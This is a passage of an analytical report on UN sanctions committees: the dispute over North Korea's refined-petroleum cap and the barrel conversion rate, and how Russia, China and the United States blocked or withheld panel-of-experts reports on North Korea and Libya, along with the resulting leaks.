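| 8.4 | Gasoline, in the panel's report | 472,100 | 94.4% | 90% |
| 8.5 | Gasoline, in the UN yearbook | 477,800 | 95.6% | 95%, stop deliveries |

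Reported sales did not exceed 500,000 barrels at any of these rates. Only the last row reaches 475,000 barrels, the level at which deliveries had to stop, and its rate would apply only if Russia and China had sold only gasoline. The committee later published its own total for 2019 of 466,783 barrels, which is just above 90 per cent of the cap and about 8,200 barrels below the level at which deliveries had to stop.

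The 90 per cent notice would have come too late to matter. By January 2020 the two countries had reported 53,626 tons, with Russia's December sales still missing. Converted to barrels at the average rate implied by the committee's later total, that is about 445,000, which is below the 90 per cent mark. The total seems to have passed that mark only with Russia's December sales, which the committee would have heard about after the year was over.

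Reported sales were lower in 2018. The two published figures for that year, 41,459 tons and the committee's 401,054 barrels, do not match, since they could be equal only if the fuel were much lighter than gasoline. Late or corrected reports may explain the gap, but both figures are well below the cap.

Reported trade alone therefore never exceeded the cap. The American case depended on the unreported tanker deliveries, and even with a perfect conversion rate, the committee would not have known how much fuel those tankers carried.

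The missing conversion rate still helped Russia and China. Without it, the Secretary could not determine when to send even the routine notices, and the two governments could dispute the conversion used in any total that combined smuggled and reported fuel. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña point out that Russian and Chinese energy companies use standard commercial rates, and that neither government ever proposed a rate to the committee.

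### Whether exports were lawful without the notice

Russia later argued that without the Secretary's notice, exporting refined petroleum to North Korea was "fully in line" with the sanctions. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña accept this reading and suggest that the missing notice also gave legal cover to smuggled fuel. States must seize ships in their ports that they reasonably suspect of prohibited activity, but on this view petroleum exports were not formally prohibited until the notice went out.

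The argument is fairly strong for the sales that Russia and China reported. The resolution tells states to stop when they receive the 95 per cent notice, and a supplier acting in good faith may have no other way of knowing how much others have delivered. But the exception covers only 500,000 barrels a year, whether or not the Secretary has sent the notice. A supplier that knew the total was higher could not easily claim that its next cargo was legal.

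It is much weaker for the smuggled fuel. An unreported delivery does not meet the exception's first condition, so it falls under the general ban even if North Korea has imported almost nothing that year. The separate ban on ship-to-ship transfers does not depend on the cap. The committee had already acted on this basis in March 2018, when its listings were mainly for ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum. Russia and China must have let those listings through. They had accepted that ships were smuggling fuel to North Korea, but they would not let the committee estimate the total.

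The notice would therefore have changed little legally for smugglers. Its main legal effect would have been on Russia and China, which would have had to stop otherwise legal sales because other suppliers had used up the allowance. They stood to lose from the American request and could block it by withholding their agreement.

### The requests of 2019 and 2020

The United States tried again on 11 June 2019, with 25 other states. They reported 70 tanker deliveries by 23 April and estimated that the tankers would have delivered 1.093 million barrels if fully loaded. According to the panel's midterm report, published by the UN Security Council, tankers one-third full would also have broken the cap, but only after adding the fuel that Russia and China had reported. That fuel came to about 23,200 tons by April, or roughly 185,000 barrels at 8.0 barrels per ton. If the tankers were only one-third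 full, the request therefore depended on converting the Russian and Chinese tons into barrels, and there was no agreed conversion rate.

Russia and China replied on 18 June, before that day's deadline. Russia called a decision "premature", and China wanted "more evidence and information". An unnamed Security Council diplomat quoted in The Diplomat put North Korea's 2018 imports at 3.5 million barrels, seven times the cap. If that figure was right, the trade Russia and China reported was only about a ninth of the total, and halting it would have left most of the supply in place.

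The American evidence was much stronger by November 2019. Large foreign tankers had begun delivering directly to Nampo instead of meeting North Korean ships at sea. The United States counted 64 such deliveries in the first ten months of the year, which came to 560,000 barrels even if each ship was only a third full. That exceeds the cap without counting North Korean tankers or the reported trade. In December Sierra Leone's maritime authority told the committee that ships flying its flag had delivered refined petroleum to North Korea. Nobody had reported any of those shipments within the required 30 days. Russia and China still asked for more conclusive evidence.

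On 24 July 2020, 43 states sent the committee a report on 56 illegal shipments from the first five months of that year, with satellite images of 20 of them. They estimated that these shipments and the reported trade together came to between 600,000 and 1.6 million barrels. Russia and China each replied three days later, questioning the report's objectivity and saying that there was too little imagery. They also noted that the committee had "yet to reach an agreement on the conversion rate", which made any attempt to convert their figures from tons to barrels "ill-founded". The committee could not agree on a rate without Russia and China, so they were citing a lack of agreement that they had helped to prolong. The United States answered that the evidence was sufficient, according to the panel's next report, which the UN Security Council published in August.

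Germany chaired the committee in 2019 and 2020. After failing to broker agreement on a rate, its ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, raised the matter in the Security Council under "any other business" on 17 November 2020. The discussion did not resolve it. Afterwards he told reporters that Russia and China had been stalling for three years and were "politicising this topic".

A Chinese spokesperson replied that the resolution did not specify a unit of measurement and that Germany was misusing its position as chair. China was partly right about the unit. Paragraph 5 states the cap in barrels but only requires suppliers to report "the amount" of their sales, so Heusgen had slightly overstated the requirement when he claimed that the resolutions obliged them to report in barrels.

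### How well the Russian and Chinese case holds up

Russia and China had reasonable grounds for caution in July 2018. The United States was inferring cargoes from port calls, its lowest estimate barely exceeded the cap, and the resolution set no standard of proof. A mistaken notice would have cut off legal fuel for more than five months in a country where, according to the resolution, 41 per cent of the people were undernourished. It might also have disturbed the diplomacy that followed the June summit in Singapore between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. The United States also blocked action after the summit, when it stopped a Chinese proposal for the Council to signal that it might ease the sanctions.

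A few weeks of checking would have been fair, but the objections did not weaken as the evidence grew. Some of that evidence did not depend on American ship counts. The panel found that gasoline and diesel prices inside North Korea were broadly stable in 2019, which suggests that there was no shortage. *Updated Estimates of Refined Product Supply and Demand in the DPRK* (von Hippel and Hayes, 2020) estimated that the country had used considerably more fuel in 2018 and 2019 than official trade figures and states' reports to the UN suggest. Fuel use supports the claim that large amounts were arriving unreported, although it cannot show who delivered the oil or exactly when the total passed 500,000 barrels.

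The evidence available in July 2018 probably justified a finding that North Korea had broken the cap, but did not make it certain. By November 2019, it was hard to see how the country could have stayed within the cap. Russia and China had asked for more proof without saying how much would be enough, and nobody on the committee had to decide whether the existing proof was sufficient.

The dispute over units was easy to solve. After four years of uncertainty, according to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate*, the committee published official conversion rates for five kinds of fuel and an average rate for when the supplier does not specify the type. It also converted the old Russian and Chinese reports into barrels.

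By then the reported trade was small. Russia and China reported 148,780 barrels for 2020, and for 2021 China reported 91,909 and Russia none, according to *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap* (Ji, 2022).

The dispute over the cap continued after the rate was settled. According to a draft panel report described in NK Pro's *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*, fifty countries concluded that North Korea had imported at least 525,000 barrels in 2021. Russia and China rejected this conclusion too. The excess over the cap was much smaller than in the estimates for 2019, partly because illegal deliveries had fallen sharply while North Korea kept its borders closed against Covid-19. The draft put reported imports for 2021 at just over 38,000 barrels, less than half the total on the committee's website by March 2022. Even with an agreed rate, a notice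 cannot take effect in time if suppliers report their sales months late.

### The cap in 2025 and 2026

Paragraph 5 has no end date, so the allowance renews every January. North Korea could legally import 500,000 barrels in 2025, and the same limit applies in 2026. The official rates now let the Secretary add up reported sales without asking the committee how to convert them, but unreported deliveries are no easier to count than they were in 2018.

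They may be harder to count because the panel of experts no longer exists. Its mandate ended on 30 April 2024, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK North Korea sanctions fact sheet*, after Russia vetoed an extension. A government that wanted the committee to declare a breach in 2026 would have to gather its own evidence, without UN investigators to check it. For at least the first eight months of that year, the committee receiving its request would also have had no chair. Russia or China could still have blocked the request by placing a hold.

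## The 2018 North Korea panel report, amended and then withheld

While the 1718 Committee was arguing about tankers in the summer of 2018, its panel of experts submitted a report on how North Korea was evading sanctions. Russia blocked the report because it disliked the text. The experts amended it, and the United States then objected to the changes and blocked the new version. The report seems never to have been published.

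The United States and Russia fought over the panel's report, even though it was not binding, because Russia had already ruled out a stronger measure. In August 2018, Russia stopped an American request to list two Russian shipping companies and six of their ships over oil deliveries to North Korea, according to The Daily Star's *US anger at Russia changes to UN N Korea report*. With no prospect of a listing, the report was the best remaining chance of an official UN document that named Russian companies.

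### From August to October 2018

The Council resolution that renewed the panel's mandate in March 2018 required a midterm report. The panel had to give it to the committee and, after the committee had discussed it, to the Council by 7 September. Before the report could go to the wider UN membership, it had to pass a two-day no-objection procedure. Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* describes these steps and most of what followed.

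The panel submitted the report in early August, and it leaked almost at once. AFP's *Russia blocks publication of UN report critical of N. Korea* (2018) quotes a 62-page copy that the agency obtained that month. Newspapers had therefore published the main findings before any government blocked the report.

The committee discussed the report several times. Russia complained about its contents and about the leaks, which it asked the UN Secretariat to investigate. On 30 August the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told reporters that the report was on hold "because we disagree on certain elements of the report", but he would not say which ones. A diplomat told AFP that Russia objected mainly to a passage on North Korea exceeding its oil cap. Other diplomats, cited in *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report* (Lederer, 2018), said more broadly that the panel had relied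 heavily on American intelligence that Russia considered wrong.

Karen Pierce, the British ambassador and Council president that month, called it "an interesting question as to whether you should be objecting to an independent report", according to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* (2018).

The experts accepted some of Russia's amendments and sent the new text to the Council in the week of 10 September, apparently a few days late. The United States objected within the two days. On 13 September its ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused the panel of "caving to Russian pressure" and called the episode "a stain" on the panel's work. She said the panel should release the original report.

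Haley chaired the Council's public meeting on 17 September because the United States held the presidency. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *8353rd meeting* (2018), shows each ambassador accusing the other of keeping the report from the public, and each was right about a different version. Six weeks later the United States was still blocking publication, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2018).

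### What the experts changed

No copy of the amended report has been published, so the comparison depends on unnamed diplomats and on what the two ambassadors told the Council. According to Arab News' *US accuses Russia of covering up breaches of N.Korea sanctions* (2018), one diplomat said the panel had removed some references to Russians accused of breaking the sanctions. Another said several paragraphs on Russian oil trade had been cut.

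Haley told the Council that evidence of Russian violations had disappeared from "the open section of the report". Nebenzia called it a lie that Russia had removed a section on violations by a Russian company. He said the section was still in the report, but in a confidential appendix and with some additional details.

The two statements are compatible. If the panel moved the section to a confidential appendix, Council members could still read it, but the shipowners, banks and insurers who use these reports could not. Nebenzia's denial was accurate about the document as a whole, but the dispute was about the public part.

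Nebenzia had a stronger case about the *Patriot*, the Russian tanker that had passed fuel to another ship at sea in April 2018. Haley cited the transfer as proof of Russian cheating, and Nebenzia answered that the panel's first draft had cleared the tanker of any breach. That is plausible, because the Council had banned ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels, and the receiving ship, the *Wan Heng 11*, did not yet fly that flag. Belize had struck it off its register in February, but it was still broadcasting as a Belize vessel around the time of the transfer. It switched to a North Korean identity in June. A crew that knew the fuel was going to North Korea would still have been in breach, since any unreported delivery there was illegal. But the receiving ship's flag status gave the panel a legal reason for caution unrelated to Russian pressure.

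### What came back in March 2019

The panel's final report covered the year to 1 February 2019, including the months the midterm report had covered. The panel gave it to the committee on 1 February, and the committee considered it on 21 February. The UN Security Council published it on 5 March, almost six months after the midterm report had been due at the Council.

Some of the leaked wording reappeared. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘cheating’ on North Korea sanctions, says US envoy to the UN* states that the Wall Street Journal had seen the first version and reported that it called the latest sanctions "ineffective". The table compares what is known of that version with the final report.

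| Subject | First version, August 2018 | Final report, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal fuel transfers at sea | "Massive increase" | "Massive increase" |
| The latest sanctions | "Ineffective" | "Ineffective" |
| The oil cap | North Korea had exceeded it, according to a diplomat | One state said so and another queried it; the panel lacked definitive evidence |
| The *Patriot* | Not in breach, according to Nebenzia | Describes the transfer without calling it illegal |
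| Russian companies | Accused at least one of violations | Names several, and prints Russia's replies |

The final report still criticized Russia. It named Gudzon, a Russian shipping company linked to the *Patriot*, as a company that North Korea's fuel brokers were said to use. (Nebenzia had not named the company in the confidential appendix, so it may not have been Gudzon.) The report also said that governments had to expel Han Jang Su, the Moscow representative of a North Korean bank, whom Russia had accredited as a diplomat. It found that a North Korean construction company co-owned a business on the Russian island of Sakhalin that had won supply contracts from Russian state agencies in June 2018. Russia replied that joint ventures did not exist as a legal form under Russian law. The panel printed the reply but still concluded that the business broke the sanctions.

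At least one of the final report's findings on Russia was probably new rather than restored from the first version. It concerned a company registered at the address of the North Korean consulate in Vladivostok. The panel wrote to Russia about the company on 13 August 2018, when the committee already had the first version.

The passage on the oil cap seems to have changed the most. If AFP's diplomatic source described the first version correctly, the panel went from stating that North Korea had exceeded the cap to reporting that two governments disagreed about whether it had. Russia had wanted this finding changed more than any other. But it had also been asking for better evidence since July, and the estimates had real weaknesses, so the experts may have changed their minds honestly. The published text doesn't settle whether they did, since its summary is harsher on this point than its body,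 perhaps as a compromise between experts who disagreed.

### Whether the panel gave in

Nebenzia defended the amendments by arguing that the first version was not objective, because the panel was "held hostage to the view of Washington". He said the experts had sent Russia questions and then left out its answers. He also said that the committee's rules allowed consultation with governments about a report, that changes at that stage were normal, and that every expert, including the American, had signed the new version. In his view, the pressure on the panel came from the government that was now telling it to withdraw a text it had agreed on.

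Russia was right that a report accusing a government should print that government's answer. Nebenzia asked for replies to have "equal transparency" with the accusations. But moving a section to a confidential appendix makes the accusation less transparent, and the panel could have satisfied him by printing Russia's answer next to the accusation.

The final report included doubts about some of its findings in footnotes. One footnote gives Russia's explanation that Gudzon had chartered the *Patriot* to another company in July 2017 and no longer controlled what it carried. The same footnote states that the panel had no images of two other transfers that a government had reported. The report also lists Syria as one of North Korea's two most lucrative arms markets, and a footnote records that two of the experts noted a lack of statistics.

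The signatures are weaker evidence than Nebenzia suggested. They show that the experts agreed to the amended text, but not why. Haley said that Russia had apparently threatened to stop the report unless the panel hid the evidence. She offered no proof of a threat, but Russia hardly needed to make one in private, because it had already announced its hold on 30 August. The experts submitted the new version about two weeks later. They had a deadline, and may have thought a report with some sections moved to an appendix was better than no report.

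The American position also had a drawback. The first version also covered North Korean coal exports and attempts to sell arms in Yemen, Libya and Sudan, and nobody had reported that Russia objected to those parts. By blocking the amended report, the United States kept them from official publication as well. Its best argument was that if a hold could get a passage moved out of public view, other governments would try the same thing with later reports. Refusing did fairly little harm, since most of the contents had leaked and a final report was due within months.

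Haley asked every member of the Council to go on record in support of releasing the original report. Her allies gave her partial support, but none expressly asked for the original text. Sweden said that it was "never acceptable" for governments to try to influence a panel's findings. France regretted "obstructions" to the report. Poland came closest to Haley's position, saying that "once established, facts should not be negotiated" and that it was gravely concerned by attempts to change the panel's conclusions after they were submitted. Britain wanted the report submitted "in its usual form", an ambiguous phrase.

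Security Council Report mentions only the American objection to the amended text. Nebenzia also claimed that all the interested delegations, including the American one, had accepted a compromise before the United States changed its mind, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the allies' silence about the original suggests that at least some of them found the amended report acceptable, or preferred it to none, even though they disliked how the changes were made.

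Other members focused less on who had pressured whom. Côte d'Ivoire said the main obstacle was disagreement over how to calculate North Korea's oil imports. Kazakhstan thought it natural for a report to cause disagreement and stressed that its facts and statistics must be fully proven. Poland also complained that the committees' guidelines were much more restrictive than the Council's own rules and left a chair little room to act, even on procedure. That may be the most useful remark in the record, because the Council could arguably treat publication as a procedural matter, which no permanent member could veto.

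### Earlier reports that China blocked

China had been blocking North Korea reports since the panel's first years, although both governments spoke in 2018 as if the other had done something new. China held up the panel's 2010 report for six months before allowing its release that November, according to Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea Sanctions Report* (2010). The panel's report alleged that North Korea might have supplied missile and nuclear technology to Syria, Iran and Burma.

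China did not relent over the panel's next final report, which covered 2010 and 2011. The panel submitted the 81-page report on 13 May 2011, according to IDSA's *North Korea and Iran Partner in Ballistic Missiles Trade*. The report described regular exchanges of missile technology between North Korea and Iran through a "neighboring third country". Diplomats said the country was China, according to SpaceDaily's *West worries about N Korea sanctions loopholes*.

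Reuters had excerpts within days, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea-Iran* (2011) shows, and China blocked the release of the 2011 report on 17 May. A copy is easy to find on the website of the National Committee on North Korea (NCNK), an American organisation. NCNK's *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report* attributes the lack of publication to disagreement in the sanctions committee.

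A leaked report is easier to dismiss than a published one. China's Foreign Ministry called this one a "so-called 'internal UN document'" and said it did not represent the position of the Council or the committee. A published report would not have represented their position either, but the ministry could not have called a numbered Council document internal.

Russia used the same power a month later to block a report by the panel on Iran. Western diplomats said the report accused Iran of shipping weapons to Syria. Russia's deputy ambassador objected to "unverified or politicized information", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Release of Iran Report* (2011). Nebenzia made much the same argument in 2018.

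### Drafts written with a block in mind

A government that can stop a report can also influence it before the panel submits it. The experts know which governments might object and to what, and that one objection could block the whole report. To avoid one, they can leave a company out, describe a country without naming it, or say that an investigation is continuing.

The clearest evidence comes from the drafting of the 2012 report, which Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, described in Arms Control Wonk's *China and the POE DPRK Report* (2012). That April, North Korea had paraded new missiles on very large carrier vehicles from a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. Hibbs learned that China would approve the draft only if the panel did not mention the export. In the published report, the panel includes a picture of one of the vehicles but does not say that it came from China. The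 panel reaches no conclusion about whether the sale broke the sanctions and writes that it "will further examine this".

Hibbs was not on the panel and did not name his informants. He also reported that China was far from the only source of objections during the drafting. But the published text fits his account. The panel did have an innocent reason to postpone a verdict, because China said the manufacturer had sold the vehicles to North Korea's forestry ministry for carrying timber and that they were not on any list of banned goods. Hibbs found this hard to believe, since the vehicles were too big for North Korean forest roads and the manufacturer had previously sold that type only to the Chinese army. Even if China's story was true, it would explain why the panel did not call the sale a violation, but not why it left out where the vehicles were made.

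In 2011 the experts avoided naming China as the transit country, but China still blocked the report. According to Hibbs, the Chinese member of the panel would not sign it, so the block may have begun among the supposedly independent experts, before any government had to object in the committee. In 2012 the Chinese expert was ready to publish, and the report came out without the Chinese export. The other experts could reasonably have concluded that vague wording was not always enough and that they had to settle sensitive passages with the governments concerned beforehand.

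It is hard to know how often this happens. Experts may avoid naming a country because their evidence is thin, because a government gave them information in confidence, or because they expect a block, and the published text looks the same in each case. If they drop a passage before submitting the report, there is also no hold or objection to find. Outsiders know about the 2012 bargain because somebody told Hibbs, and could see that the 2018 report had changed because the first version had leaked.

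## The Libya panel's 2020 interim report and the leaks

Two years after the North Korea dispute, Russia and China stopped publication of another panel report, this time on Libya. The governments disagreed about whether an interim report should be public at all, rather than about particular passages, and no rule settled the question.

The Council banned arms supplies to Libya in February 2011, during the uprising that toppled Muammar Gaddafi. By 2020 a UN-recognised government in Tripoli, in the west, was competing for the country with Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east who had just spent 14 months trying to capture the city. Both sides were getting weapons and fighters from abroad, although several of the foreign governments involved had promised at a conference in Berlin that January to respect the embargo.

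### What the resolutions left open

Resolution 2509 of February 2020 required the panel to give the Council an interim report "on its work" by 15 September and a final report, with findings and recommendations, by 15 March 2021. Neither this resolution nor the earlier ones specified whether the reports were for the Council alone or for the public, according to Security Council Report's *Libya Sanctions*. In practice, since the panel's creation in 2011, its final reports had been published, usually without parts of the annexes, while its interim reports had stayed confidential.

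The wording slightly favours confidentiality, since "on its work" sounds like a progress report. But the panel also put findings in its interim reports, and nothing in the resolution forbade publishing them. The practice was also specific to this committee. Heusgen, the North Korea committee's German chair, said in December 2020 that its panel published reports twice a year (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 18 December 2020 from the President of the Security Council*, 2020).

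### The report and the refusals

The Libya committee received the interim report on 20 August 2020, and the Associated Press had seen it by September. AP's *Russia, China blocking report into Libya conflict arms embargo violations* reports that the experts found Turkey and Qatar breaking the embargo to support the Tripoli government, and the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Jordan breaking it to support Haftar. The experts called the embargo "totally ineffective" and faulted Egypt and Syria for failing to inspect suspicious cargo. They also accused 11 companies, including the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor that they estimated had supplied Haftar with 800 to 1,200 mercenaries.

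Russia wanted the report kept confidential, and China did too, though less insistently. Günter Sautter, the German deputy ambassador who chaired the committee, tried to negotiate and then took the matter to the Council, as the committee's guidelines allow. He raised it on 25 September under "any other business" in closed consultations. Council members talk in these consultations but do not vote, so Germany still needed unanimous agreement from the same 15 governments. Russia and China refused again. One diplomat told AFP that they had not "been able to name any compelling argument", International Business Times reported.

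Sautter was then due to brief the Council on the committee's work on 19 November. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 September from the President of the Security Council* (2020) contains the text of his previous briefing, from 2 September, which lists letters received, exemption requests, a meeting with 18 invited states, and a tanker drifting off the coast. Sautter mentioned that the panel had identified three entities and one individual as candidates for sanctions, but he did not name them.

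The committee could not agree even on its November briefing. Sautter told the Council that he had cancelled it because one member had blocked "a mere factual account of what has happened since September" (UN Security Council, 2020). An honest account of those weeks would presumably have mentioned the row over the interim report, which may be why the member objected. Sautter did not name the member, but the international lawyer Talmon (2021), in *Germany faces difficulties as chair of the Libya Sanctions Committee*, believes he meant Russia. Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, did not mention the cancelled briefing in his statement that day, though he expressed concern about reports of embargo violations and said that mercenaries were fuelling the conflict.

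Germany got a little of the report into the official record. Its national statement on 2 September complained, without naming anyone, that members of the Council were involved in violations. On 16 December Sautter went further in his farewell briefing as the committee's chair, citing the panel's "reporting on the presence of the Wagner Group and Syrian mercenaries" and on arms from Turkey and the Emirates. He probably did not need the committee's approval, since these were parting reflections rather than a report on its behalf. The UN published his remarks as a Council document. They contained only one sentence of findings, which did not name Qatar, Jordan, the other ten companies or Russia.

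The delay mattered because the two camps in Libya signed a ceasefire on 23 October 2020 that gave foreign fighters 90 days to leave, until 21 January 2021. An official account of who had sent them would have been most useful in those three months, but the final report was not due until March. The final report, published in 2021, seems to have been no milder than the interim one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*, which apparently describes it, quotes the experts as again calling the embargo "totally ineffective".

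### Russia's two arguments

Russia's first argument, according to Talmon, was that publication would set a precedent, because the panel's earlier interim reports had not been published. This was true, and there is a decent case for the old practice. An interim report comes in the middle of an investigation, and publishing it can warn a smuggler or accuse somebody who has not yet had a chance to answer. But Russia is not on record as having made that case. It relied on the practice itself, which doesn't explain why publication would have been harmful. Still, Russia could fairly have asked why the committee should drop a nine-year-old practice for a report that accused Russia.

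The second argument was that the experts had taken their conclusions from the open press and that many were mere allegations. Outsiders cannot test this because Russia's refusal prevents them from reading the footnotes. The panel's general finding about the embargo had support from elsewhere in the UN. On 2 September Stephanie Williams, the acting head of the UN mission in Libya, told the Council that some 70 supply flights had landed in the east for Haftar since 8 July, and 30 in the west for the government. She called this a "blatant violation" of the embargo. She did not say which countries had sent the planes, so her account does not corroborate the panel's accusations against particular states.

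The UN Panel of Experts on Libya writes in *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026) that it treats open sources as initial information and looks for further evidence before it finds a violation. The 2026 panel is not the 2020 panel, and a statement of method does not prove that anyone followed it. Still, if the 2020 experts had relied too heavily on newspapers, publishing their interim report would have been the quickest way to show it.

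### Germany's proposal for majority votes

In his farewell briefing, Sautter said that the committee had often failed to meet its responsibility because it could decide only unanimously. He suggested that its work would improve if a majority could decide at least the procedural questions. Heusgen told the same meeting that the North Korea committee's failure to act on known smuggling ships called the consensus principle into serious question.

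The proposal would probably have allowed the interim report to be published. Security Council Report identified only Russia and China as opponents and described other members as strongly in favour. The proposal might also have allowed the November briefing, which only one member had blocked. It would not have applied to listings, which are clearly not procedural.

Publication is less clear, and Sautter did not define his terms. Releasing a report looks procedural because it does not bind or punish anyone. But Russia would surely have replied that being accused in a UN document of breaking an arms embargo is a serious matter for a state. Under the existing rules, the committee would have needed consensus to decide which view was right.

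The change needed the agreement of the governments that stood to lose by it. Sautter had started to revise the committee's guidelines, which dated from 2011, but had not finished when Germany left the Council two weeks later. The Council could have imposed majority voting by resolution, but any permanent member could have vetoed it. Talmon thought it highly unlikely that Russia or any other permanent member would accept the idea. The United States had used the consensus rule to block the amended North Korea report in 2018, so Russia would not have been alone in wanting to keep that rule.

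Germany was also badly placed to propose settling procedural questions by majority. It had several times used the Council's rules of procedure to outmanoeuvre Russia, according to GPIL's *Russia accuses Germany of bringing “dissent, division and negative emotion”*, an article on the University of Bonn's site about German practice in international law. Russia must have seen the proposal as another such manoeuvre.

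### Leaks as a way round the committee

By the time the Council discussed the interim report, newspapers had printed its main findings. Such leaks were normal for the Libya panel's reports. In early May 2020 somebody had leaked a confidential panel report on mercenaries, which found that Wagner had deployed around 1,200 men to support Haftar since 2018. The report also covered Turkey's recruitment of Syrian fighters and an unfinished inquiry into similar recruitment by Russia. The Kremlin denied any ties to Wagner.

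The May leak also complicates Russia's complaint about press sources. By September, some of what the press knew about Wagner in Libya came from the panel, so even when a claim appears in both a newspaper and the interim report, the experts may not have copied it from the newspaper.

Talmon suggests that chairs and members who want to name violators now prefer leaking and publicly exposing the blocking states. Nobody has shown who leaked the August report. It could have been any of 15 governments, UN staff or the experts themselves.

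Parts of a panel's final report can stay confidential even when the rest is published. The Libya panel investigated alleged bribery among participants in the UN-sponsored political talks that opened in Tunis in November 2020, and put the results in annex 13 of its report, which stayed confidential. Libya Update reported a complaint by the Libyan activist Mohamed Eljarh that the UN had deprived Libyans of the annex. There may have been good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting witnesses or people whom the allegations might wrongly damage, but Libyans had an interest in knowing whether anyone had bought votes in talks meant to lead to a new government.

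### The 2026 report, leaked and published

Readers can check a leak of the panel's most recent final report against the official text. The panel gave the report to the committee on 19 February 2026, and the committee discussed it on 24 March. A week later several outlets had a copy. Middle East Eye's *Leaked UN report reveals Haftar family is smuggling oil and arms* describes a 288-page document that was due for release on 9 April.

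That date passed, and on 13 April Security Council Report's *Libya* (2026) was still relying on media accounts for the findings. The next day the Council voted unanimously to renew the panel and the measures against oil smuggling. The report came out on Sunday 19 April, according to AP's *Libya fueled war in Sudan with Colombian mercenaries and equipment*, but it is dated 24 March. The 15 members had therefore read it before they voted, when the leak was still the only source for everyone else.

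The accounts of the leaked copy come from Middle East Eye and, for the mercenaries, from Alwasat's *UN Panel of Experts Reveals Transport of Mercenaries from Colombia and Syria* (2026). The published column follows Lester's summary in *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) for the states in breach.

| Subject | Leaked copy, as reported in March | Published report |
|---|---|---|
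| Oil money diverted through Arkenu, a private Libyan company | Over $3 billion | Over $3 billion |
| Period of the diversion | October 2024 to February 2026 | January 2024 to November 2025 |
| Fuel smuggling | Had spread from Benghazi to other eastern ports, with new facilities at Benghazi and Ras Lanuf | The same, with Tobruk also named |
| Control of the state oil company | Armed groups linked to Ibrahim Dbeibah, the prime minister's nephew, and Saddam Haftar, Khalifa Haftar's son | Both men directly involved |
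| Colombian mercenaries sent to Sudan | Moved through Libya by armed groups | Moved with the help of a battalion under Haftar's command |
| Pakistan and Belarus | Pakistan's army chief presented weapons systems to the Haftars; Haftar's forces trained in Belarus | Both states in breach of the embargo |

The only real discrepancy is the period of the diversion, and it looks like a journalist's slip, since October 2024 to February 2026 is the period the whole report covers. Middle East Eye also describes an air bridge from the Emirates to Haftar's territory, and the Emirates are not among the five states that Lester lists as in breach (the other three are Egypt, Italy and Türkiye). But the article does not state that the leaked text found the Emirates in breach, so their absence from Lester's list is not evidence that a finding was cut. The leaked copy surfaced after the committee's discussion,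 so any bargaining over the text could have taken place earlier and might not show up in this comparison.

The report was published even though Pakistan was a member of the committee at the time. Several EU states were also members, yet the published report criticised Operation IRINI, the European Union's naval mission off Libya. Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026) describes that criticism as very serious. The report was probably published because this committee expects final reports to be public, so a government that blocks one has to explain why it is breaking with the practice, though it may be that none of these governments objected much. In 2020 the practice was against publication, so Germany had to explain why the interim report should be published.

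### What the leaks cost

Within days of the 2026 leak, Libya's prime minister, Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, moved against Arkenu's contract. On 3 April, more than two weeks before the report was published, The Geopolitical Desk's *New budget, end of Arkenu?* (2026) linked the cancellation to the leaked report, but warned that the matter was less straightforward than it seemed. Horizon Engage's *Libya* noted the irony that the prime minister's relative Ibrahim had been key to setting up the company.

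An accused government can still dismiss a leak, as China did with the North Korea report of 2011. In September 2020 the Emirati minister Anwar Gargash told reporters that he would not comment on a report he had not seen, but he also "categorically" denied much of what the press had taken from it. When a report is published, other governments and the UN can make specific requests based on it. In 2026, for example, the UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL, urged the country to carry out the panel's recommendations on oil revenue and asked the Council to help.

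Readers of a leak also depend on what a journalist finds interesting. Middle East Eye's article is mostly about the Haftars, while the published report is at least as critical of the other camp. The article does not mention the panel's findings in that report that a brigade in Tripoli killed Abdul Ghani al-Kikli, a powerful militia leader, in May 2025 on the prime minister's direct instructions, and that the killing was an arbitrary deprivation of life.

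The danger to sources is harder to measure. In its footnotes the panel identifies many informants only as members of armed groups or civilians, and it reports that armed groups in both halves of the country torture people and make them disappear. Before publication, the experts can remove details that might identify someone or move them to a confidential annex, but a person who leaks an earlier copy may leave those details in. Middle East Eye did not identify any of the panel's informants, but another leaker or newspaper might be less careful, and people who fear this will be less willing to talk to the panel.

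Talmon adds that bypassing the agreed procedure may undermine trust and sharpen disagreements in the Council. It probably does, and Russia had also complained about leaks over North Korea. But Russia's refusal to publish had damaged trust too, and without the leaks the public would have learned almost nothing of the 2020 findings until the following spring. Germany and its allies would have done better to get a sentence on publication into the resolution that set the panel's mandate, before anyone knew whom the next report would accuse. Russia could have blocked that too, but only with a public veto and without a particular report to complain about.

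The Council renewed the panel in April 2026 with its mandate unchanged, according to UNSMIL. The next interim report is due in December 2026 and will be confidential if past practice holds.

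## Holds on appointing the experts

Committee members blocked the North Korea and Libya reports after the experts had written them, so somebody could still leak the findings. A member can also act earlier by stopping the UN from hiring the experts. In 2025 Russia held up appointments to the panel on the Central African Republic (CAR) for six months. The panel's one-page midterm report arrived more than four months late and explained why the panel had missed the deadline, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026).

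### How experts get the job

The UN Secretariat asks governments for candidates. One UN call for the Central African Republic panel invites member states to send names and CVs, and requires candidates to be fluent in English and French. The Secretariat then sends the committee a list of proposed experts, and the committee has to clear each name. The experts work as consultants, and their appointments last only as long as the panel's mandate, which is usually about a year.

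After each renewal of the mandate, any of the 15 members can therefore stop the appointments, even if it has just voted for the renewal. So experts who want another year have a reason not to offend any of those governments.

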